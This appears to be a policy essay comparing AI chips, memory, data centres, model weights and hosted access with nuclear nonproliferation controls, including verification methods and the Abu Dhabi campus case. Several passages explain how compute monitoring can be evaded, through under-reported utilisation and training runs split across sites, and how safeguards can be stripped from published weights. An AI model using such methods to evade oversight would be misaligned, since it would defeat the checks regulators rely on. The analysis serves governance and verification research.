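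How long the gap lasts depends on how fast Chinese output grows relative to world output. Suppose Chinese output is a tenth of the world's and triples every year, while world output grows 2.5-fold a year. China would need more than twelve years to catch up. Neither rate will hold for that long, and a breakthrough in lithography or memory would change the result. But the example shows why a domestic chip industry can grow very fast and still leave a country short of chips.

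### Memory and the finished chip compared

HBM is easier to withhold than the chips. Three companies in two allied countries make nearly all of it, and they sell it in bulk to a small number of chip designers and packaging plants. An unfamiliar buyer asking for a million stacks would therefore stand out, unlike one asking for a few servers. The lead time is probably three to five years for an adequate generation of HBM, and somewhat longer for volume production. This is shorter than the lead time for EUV machines because CXMT already makes ordinary memory and is learning to stack it. Individual stacks are tiny and nearly impossible to trace, so suppliers have to control them before they leave the factory. Suppliers can do this, but it would have been more effective in 2022.

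The number of holders of finished chips varies by stage of the supply chain. One company fabricates nearly all of the chips made outside China, fewer than ten companies design them, and thousands of owners can resell them. The lead time is close to zero for making some AI chip, since Huawei already sells one, but perhaps a decade for making enough good chips to match the American supply. Most of that decade comes from withholding lithography machines and memory, and the chip controls would be much less effective without those restrictions.

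The main weakness of controls on finished chips is that the chips are hard to inspect. A server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms and travels as ordinary freight, unlike an EUV machine. Within a few years, location checks could show which country most new chips are in. Until then, suppliers can limit how many chips reach China but have little idea where any particular chip has gone, unless it is housed with many thousands of others in a building too large to hide.

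## Large AI data centres

A large AI data centre is the counterpart of an enrichment plant, because both use thousands of controlled parts together to make a sensitive product, which for the data centre is a trained model. A single chip cannot train a frontier model, just as a single centrifuge cannot enrich enough uranium to fuel a reactor. Data centres are much easier to find than chips, though learning what goes on inside them is harder than finding them.

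### How large a training site has to be

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days. A chip of the H100 class can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed. Then:

operations per chip = 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

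chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, networking and cooling. The site therefore needs about 45 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes.

The largest site, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is more than twenty times bigger than the example site. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it had 946 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling, compared with about 40 megawatts at the example site. If Colossus 2 held only H100s and used them equally well, it could finish the 90-day run in about four days. Anyone who watched only for giant sites would miss many smaller ones that could train such a model in a few months.

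### What outsiders can see

A large site needs land, substations, cooling equipment and usually new power lines, all of which appear well before the first training run. The AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is an extreme case, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. At full capacity, the campus would use about 190 watts per square metre averaged over its 26 square kilometres, including open ground, compared with about 160 within the walls of a typical centrifuge plant.

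The exact location of the campus was not public, but in April 2026, during the war that had begun in February, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and named it as a possible target. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran may have relied on informants, so the episode does not prove that satellites alone would have been enough to find the site.

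A 45-megawatt site stands out much less, since many factories use as much power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that infrared imaging can detect heat from undeclared data centres, and that analysts can roughly estimate the operations performed from electricity use. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often such detection would raise false alarms. Even at a site that runs only AI, the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an existing one.

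An inspector needs access to the site or its records to tell these apart. A centrifuge plant, by contrast, is hard to find, but inspectors can measure what it makes once they are inside.

### Counting operations as inspectors count uranium

An inspector of data centres could adapt nuclear material accountancy, which balances the uranium entering a plant against the uranium leaving it. For each period, the balance would be:

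number of chips × top speed × time = declared work + undeclared work + unused capacity

The left-hand side is easier to establish than its nuclear equivalent. Inspectors can count chips exactly, whereas uranium passes through a plant as a gas that they must weigh and sample. Ansari adds that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, so a register could record chips as they leave the factory.

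An operator could hide computation by under-reporting how much of its chips' capacity it uses. The 32,000 chips in the example could in theory do 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the declared run uses 40 per cent of that. An operator who achieved 40 per cent but reported 30 could hide 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At a site the size of Colossus 2, the same false report could hide more than 5 × 10^26. Inspectors of large reprocessing plants have a similar problem, since a small percentage error in a large flow of plutonium can exceed the amount in a bomb.

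Inspectors can also measure how far uranium was enriched by sampling it months later. A chip keeps no trace of its past work once the operator clears its memory, so the evidence has to come from records made during the run that the operator cannot alter. Inspectors cannot detect the copying of a finished model by checking the accounts for a shortfall, as they can with diverted uranium, because the original remains in place.

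### The methods and how ready they are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware-level methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and graded each by readiness. The grades run from deployable now, through near-term (which needs engineering but no new science) and research and development, to speculative. These are the ones that bear most on checking a data centre:

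| Method | What it does | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Show which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now | Miss privately owned sites and work split between providers |
| Power monitoring | Reveals large sites and long, steady loads | Deployable now for coarse detection | Cannot identify AI training without other evidence |
| Workload classification | Infers training from patterns in power, network and chip activity | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
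| On-site inspection | Lets people check the hardware and the records | Deployable now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Secure areas on the chip | Produce a signed statement about the work done | Research and development | Existing versions do not cover large clusters |
| On-chip metering | Counts operations and can enforce a limit | Research and development | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Lets a verifier recheck parts of a declared run | Research and development | Immature protocols |
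| Multiparty approval | Stops a run from starting until several parties sign | Speculative | No prototype |

Workload classification has had encouraging results. Classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but the users of the systems tested were not trying to hide anything.

In a proof of training, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The verifier picks two consecutive snapshots, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches. This takes little compute because the verifier repeats only a few segments of the run. The verifier can confirm that a declared run took place as described but cannot detect a run that the developer never logged, so inspectors would still need to account for all the chips.

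On-chip metering would address that more directly. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops part of the chip once a permitted amount of work runs out. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip designers began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread enough some time between 2032 and 2034.

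Older chips without meters would still work. The chips Broadcom shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026 have enough computing power for about 60 sites like the one in the example.

Some campaigners are more optimistic. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" that would combine limits built into chips, licences that expire and a register of hardware. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist, but concede that some, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready. Ansari's grades suggest that this is a major concession. The methods available today are mostly records and visits, which work best when the operator is honest. Methods designed to withstand a dishonest operator are years away. Ansari proposes a realistic standard for these, which is that tampering should leave evidence, as in IAEA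 verification, but need not be impossible.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better instruments would not necessarily make states more willing to accept inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would only give each country warning of the other's large runs, and neither would have to stop developing AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks both sides might want this warning if neither expected a small lead to last.

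To check such an agreement, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even a series of bare totals may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to an analyst who also has satellite images and hiring records. As AI improves, analysts can infer more from the same data, including data they stored years earlier.

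Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying discloses less, so the other side becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt as proof that it cannot work. Daley cites the test-ban negotiation of 1963 as a precedent, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

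Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, requires the designers of a monitoring system to make the answer to the compliance question separable from everything else the system could reveal. The inspected state must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise to ignore other information is not enough. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable against a determined state. He cites research that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which covered far less than verifying a whole treaty would.

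Nuclear inspectors had something close to filterability from the start, because an inspector who weighs a cylinder of uranium and measures its enrichment learns very little about the centrifuges that filled it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a tamper-resistant meter that reported only whether a site had exceeded its limit. That method is still immature, and the methods that are ready (logs, workload analysis and visits) reveal the most information. Reducing this exposure is a stronger reason to develop on-chip metering than improving the accuracy of the count.

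Daley's feedback loop applies mainly to rivals, who would each have to expose their own sites. A supplier does not have to expose its own sites and can require access to the customer's as a condition of sale. The United States took this approach with the United Arab Emirates, at least at first.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it. The computing power was for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments would cooperate on checking customers' identities. Egan (2025) adds in *Global Compute and National Security* that the United States was to allow imports of 500,000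 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Straits Times reports that, in return, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. G42's controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser, so the company is hardly separate from the state.

The United States began cautiously, licensing chips in October 2025 only for American companies in the Emirates, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42, which was still negotiating, pointed to data centres where computing equipment is physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, and where Chinese nationals may not work. Its monitoring could also flag a customer whose computing use suggested a dangerously large training run.

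The following month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Each is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the full 35,000 chips allowed under this first licence could complete the 10^26-operation run, the most sensitive use, in about a month.

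The US government did not publish the requirements when it approved the sale, and the Middle East Institute urged it to do so in January 2026 in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). The State Department described G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as "already operational" in a statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

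On 10 July 2026 the United States replaced most of this with a list of approved buyers. Under the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients in the Emirates no longer need a licence for advanced AI chips:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

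Other buyers must still get a licence or apply to join the list. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again.

The security conditions ended with the licences. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, point out that the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres existed only as licence terms. They see no new Emirati security commitments in exchange, apart from a reported promise that G42 will become mostly American-owned. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called such commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen security. The separate American rule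 of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies may have closed part of the gap, at least for large sites.

Little of the campus is ready. Construction of the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Leber and colleagues reported in August that only a first batch of chips had arrived. In mid-November the first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year, according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026).

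After Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March, officials began to consider building the later phases as a network of sites around the country instead of on one campus. Some sites could be underground, and the most sensitive could be inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned.

### How far it resembles a black-box plant

The arrangement protects against copying better than a black-box centrifuge plant does. Urenco has to keep its customers from learning how its machines work, but owning AI chips brings G42 hardly any closer to making them, so suppliers get this protection without writing it into the contract.

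The two arrangements differ more in how suppliers control use. The Abu Dhabi deal has no published counterpart to the 20 per cent cap on enrichment, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The same chips can serve users one day and train a model the next, without any change to the equipment. G42 might detect an unusually large run by a customer through its monitoring, but this gives outsiders little assurance about G42's own runs.

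The 2025 terms partly made up for this by making American companies the operators and main users of the campus. This resembles the supplier involvement that the nuclear guidelines recommend, and it may reveal more than periodic inspection would. American companies are still partners in Stargate UAE, but G42 can now also buy chips for data centres it runs alone.

The conditions on G42's chips also lasted only about eight months before the supplier removed them, whereas nuclear suppliers are supposed to require permanent safeguards. Washington's remaining leverage is its control over future deliveries, because a data centre that stops receiving new chips soon falls behind. The campus is best described as a conditional transfer of equipment that the recipient cannot copy, with few of the original conditions still in force.

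### Smaller sites and divided training runs

A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. Developers normally keep the chips in one building because the chips need fast links to each other. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents.

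By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 in the example. The experiments show that the method works, but give little evidence of its cost at the frontier.

If dividing a run did work at that scale, the 32,000 chips could sit in ten buildings that each drew 4.5 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Daley treats this as an accounting problem. Each site might truthfully report a run below the limit, and inspectors would have to discover that the ten reports described one run. A register of chip owners would help more than satellite images, because dividing a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs.

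Egan estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, and with the same chips, the 45-megawatt site would shrink to about 16 megawatts after one year and less than 6 after two. Governments will therefore find frontier sites the easiest to see, while older capabilities will need only buildings too small to attract attention.

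Security is another reason for operators to disperse their data centres. The Emirates want smaller and buried sites as protection against missiles, but the same measures would hide construction and cooling from satellites. Inspectors could not treat a data centre inside a mountain as evidence of cheating, because it might have been built there for protection.

### Holders, lead time and inspectability

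Suppliers cannot really withhold a data centre, because the building, transformers and cooling are ordinary industrial goods that many companies know how to assemble. They can withhold the chips, or insist on operating the site themselves. The organisations that could have a large AI data centre are therefore roughly those that can obtain tens of thousands of good chips, and their number is growing.

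A state that already has chips can build a large data centre quickly. Leber and colleagues give about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt site, and the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will have taken at least 19 months from the announcement. A state without chips must wait until it can make or smuggle them, so refusing to help with construction adds almost no delay.

The main advantage of data centres over the other AI components is that they are easier to inspect. Outsiders can probably find any site of several hundred megawatts, and inspectors with access could count its chips. But until at least the early 2030s, inspectors will have to rely on records and visits to learn what those chips are computing. Rival states have good reasons to refuse access. Customers may grant it in exchange for chips, as G42 did in 2025, but only for as long as the supplier insists.

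## Model weights

A large training site produces a file that fits on an ordinary disk drive and contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Only a short program is needed to apply them to a user's input. Weights are therefore the most concentrated form of AI capability that a supplier could try to withhold, and also the easiest to copy.

### Costly to make, nearly free to copy

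A model begins training with random weights. Chips run the model to predict the next piece of a text, measure the prediction's error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. Most of what the developer's spending on chips, electricity and data produced is stored only in the final weights.

The 10^26-operation run in the data-centre example needs 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $140 million, before salaries and earlier experiments. Suppose the finished model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte:

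size of the file = 10^12 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

time to copy it = 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits a second = 800 seconds

A 10-gigabit-per-second link therefore transfers the file in about 13 minutes, roughly one ten-thousandth of the time it took to train the model. Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they would take about 37 minutes to transfer over the same link.

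Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and the copy works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips. Nothing that nuclear suppliers withhold has both properties. A state that gives away highly enriched uranium has less of it left, and a bomb uses the material up. A centrifuge design is easy to copy, but the recipient still has to build the machine, which took Pakistan about six years with Khan's blueprints.

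*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology component by component. It proposes that governments track AI chips as they track fissile material, and protect weights through information security, as they protect other secrets. That division makes sense, but weights are a more dangerous secret than a bomb design, because anyone who obtains them can run them on a fairly small number of chips, while a bomb design is useless without fissile material, which is very hard to get.

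### What a holder of the weights still needs

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them, which fit in one server, can hold the one-terabyte model with a little room left for users' text. Training the model took 32,000 chips, about 4,000 times as many as someone who obtains the weights needs to run it. Kimi K3 would need three such servers at one byte per weight.

Running the model is cheap too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Neither model completes all 32 steps on average, but an attacker can afford many attempts.

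Chip controls still limit how much a holder can do with the weights. A government running ten thousand copies at once would need about 80,000 chips, which would be very hard to get under export controls. A criminal gang or an intelligence agency with one target may need only one copy. Withholding chips therefore does much more to prevent use on a national scale than to prevent a single attack.

After a while, even the single server becomes unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year or less. But much of the world still lacks access to the hardware needed for the largest models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count showing that public cloud companies offer AI chips in only 30 countries.

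### The weight control of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included the first attempt to control weights by export rule. It added category 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions.

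Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains how this was to work:

- Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 close allies could move controlled weights to most countries without applying for a licence, if the facility that stored them met set security standards.
- For a recipient from most other countries, officials would presume that they should refuse a licence. China and other states under American arms embargoes were in the same position.
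- The United States claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips that its rules covered.
- The control did not apply to published weights, or to any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

An American company could thus have kept its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but it would have struggled to get permission to give them to a Brazilian company. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the aim as keeping the most powerful systems in the United States and a small group of allies while most trade went on as before. The arrangement resembles a black-box plant, since customers in Brazil could have used the model without holding the weights they would need to copy it.

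The threshold was a weak point. BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for capability because compute is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold, and that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, took about 5 × 10^26. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability. If these compute estimates, which Epoch labels speculative, are roughly right, the control would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

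The exemption for weaker closed models followed the same reasoning as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's discussions about dropping items that have become too widely available to control. Oddly, it also meant that a closed model would have left the control list without an official decision whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger one.

The control was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with it. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

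### Keeping the file from a capable state

Without such a rule, closed weights stay closed mainly because their developers guard them. The usual yardstick for how well they do so comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND published in 2024. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take easy opportunities
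3. organised criminal groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. the top-priority operations of those same states

RAND thought that reaching the highest levels would take much more investment over several years. Developers' documents from 2025 were consistent with this. Anthropic's security standard for its strongest models, first applied that May, was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it expressly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and level 4 only for models able to automate AI research.

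So in 2025 neither company promised to protect its weights from a major state that made stealing them a priority. Outsiders also cannot tell from these documents whether a company achieves the aims it describes. Frontier models have since become much more capable, which gives such a state more reason to try to steal their weights.

The Diffusion Rule's timetable suggests that American officials did not expect quick improvement either. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet three of its security requirements, eight months longer than they had for the rest.

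Technical fixes will not be enough to protect model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues consider patching known flaws tractable, but not insider threats, leaks by ideologically motivated staff, or the productivity lost when researchers cannot easily use the models they are building. The history of the centrifuge supports their concern about insiders, since Khan took designs from the company he worked for.

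### How soon someone publishes an equal

A state that cannot get a closed model's weights can wait until another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model. The time this takes is the most direct measure of lead time for weights. The state need not do anything during that time, unlike a state trying to acquire a centrifuge or a lithography machine.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026. Raschka, who writes books on machine learning, uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level 93 days before the estimate, and the newer Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. Kimi was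 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

Raschka's earlier figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is now 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the gap by this measure might be about six months instead of three.

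Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The same model performed about as well on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks as a closed model released five months before it. The choice of test can evidently change the measured gap by several months.

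For dangerous uses, the cybersecurity results matter more than a general index. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart report a gap of 6 to 7 months in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). AISI had described those two as among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, and had left open whether open-weight models would repeat them. By Epoch's scores, GLM-5.3 nearly did within half a year, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

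Kimi K3 shows how misleading a general ranking can be. When it launched in July, it beat the best American models in one coding test, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested it on cybersecurity. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, where models must exploit known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

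In general, benchmarks probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind closed models, and more likely six, and thought that it did better on tests than in practical work, partly because Moonshot had trained it on other models' outputs. These comparisons also leave out closed developers' unreleased models. An open-weight model of equal ability seems to appear three to five months after a closed model for general use, and about six months after it for cyberattacks.

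Preventing publication would lengthen the wait, though perhaps not by much for a state with some chips and skilled people. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored close to GPT-5, which was then five months old. By the same calculation as in the data-centre example, its final training run would have needed fewer than 2,000 H100-class chips for 90 days. Dozens of countries could plausibly assemble that many chips, but far fewer have developers who could train a comparable model with them.

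### Why one publication is enough

Khan sold centrifuge designs to a few governments, whereas a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone at once. After that, a company or state that withholds an equally good model no longer keeps that level of capability from anyone with a few servers.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. AISI notes that a developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model, and that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Others can download the weights, share copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. The safeguards built into the model help little, because a user with the weights can remove them with a little further training.

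This makes any agreement to withhold weights very fragile. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could tolerate an occasional sale by a member against the group's rules, because the sale helped only one buyer. An agreement on weights would fail for a given level of capability as soon as one developer published the weights of a model at that level. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four strongest models on one widely used index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, so several developers near the frontier already publish weights routinely.

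Developers of open-weight models sometimes delay releasing the weights. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August while it finished safety work, but by mid-October Epoch was ranking it as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity. A delay of a few weeks helps defenders, but it depends on the developer's goodwill.

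Governments have mostly left published weights alone. Tech Brew reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 covers only closed models. One likely reason is that a safety review achieves little if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. But the framework therefore leaves out the models that nobody can recall, while a closed model's developer could still correct a mistake. NTIA, a US agency that studied open weights, suggested a partial remedy: treating the strongest closed models as an early sign of what open ones will be able to do. With a gap of about half a year, a government that tests a closed model has that long to prepare for open models that match it.

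### The case for publication

Supporters of open weights make practical arguments that even AISI largely accepts. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their needs, and pay only for computing. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

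Open weights also free users from dependence on a foreign supplier, because nobody can withdraw or alter weights that a user already holds. A government that relies on an American company's hosted model may fear being cut off, as buyers of reactor fuel do, and Washington's sudden export-control order on two Anthropic models in June 2026 can only have strengthened that fear. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open weights give most poorer countries one of their few realistic ways to control their own advanced AI, because they cannot train such models themselves. His argument is close to the complaint that non-aligned states make about enrichment, except that several suppliers are already giving model weights away.

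Gomes also argues that restriction can make the world less safe. Users who cannot get a model openly may turn to unmonitored channels or to providers outside Western rules, where regulators see less. He cites chip smuggling and employees' use of banned AI tools as evidence. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions leave more capability in dangerous hands than free publication would. He proposes governing the chips that models run on instead, using hardware that can attest to what it is doing. That would be a real alternative, but the necessary chips are years away, and older ones would still run any weights already published.

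Both attackers and defenders of computer systems can use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

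Recent evidence favours Papadatos on speed. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes that month's run of critical software flaws as the moment the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also thinks the strain on emergency responders may show that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. It is still unknown whether the repairs can keep pace with each new publication.

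The case for publishing weights is strong when a model's worst uses are minor or already widespread, as with the Māori speech models and the cassava app. It weakens as models improve, because the benefits grow gradually, but a single release can introduce a dangerous ability. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

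### Holders, lead time and inspectability

Few companies hold the weights of the most capable models. In October 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another on Epoch's index, and none of the three companies publishes the weights of its best models. The best open-weight model is a few months behind them, and anyone can download it. A leak has the same effect as publication if the thief passes the file on. One leaked copy of the weights gives the recipient the whole model, whereas a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power.

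The lead time for model weights is roughly three to seven months, the shortest of any component considered so far, compared with perhaps a decade for enough good chips. A refused state that wants to equal the newest American models will stay a few months behind for as long as the open developers do, which could matter in a military contest. A state that wants some fixed ability, such as writing working exploits, only has to wait. The main benefit of withholding weights is therefore time for others to prepare, for example by repairing software before the ability to attack it becomes common.

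Inspectors can do very little with model weights, because copying a file leaves nothing missing from anyone's inventory. A developer may be able to show that it guards its own copy well, but nobody can show that no other copy exists. Inspectors would have to look for the chips that run the model, and a single server is far too small to find.

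## Hosted access in place of the component

Nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell enrichment plants partly because they could sell fuel instead. An AI developer can make a similar offer by keeping a model's weights on its own computers and selling access to the model. The owner of AI chips can likewise keep the chips and rent out computing time. Selling access to a model is more like selling fuel than renting out chips is, because a customer who rents chips can leave with a newly trained model.

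### What the supplier can see, limit and cut off

The developer of a hosted model can check every prompt and answer, and it knows the customer's account, payment details and internet address. It can refuse particular requests, cap usage, or close the account.

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how far this control can go. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, look for and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and an older model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

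A company that rents out chips usually knows less, because a customer who rents bare machines installs its own software.

| | Reactor fuel | Hosted model | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Its own deliveries; IAEA inspectors check the rest | Every prompt and answer | Chips and hours used, but often not the work |
| What it can limit | Quantity and enrichment | Type and amount of use | Number of chips and hours |
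| When a cut-off takes effect | When the customer's stock runs out | At once | At once |
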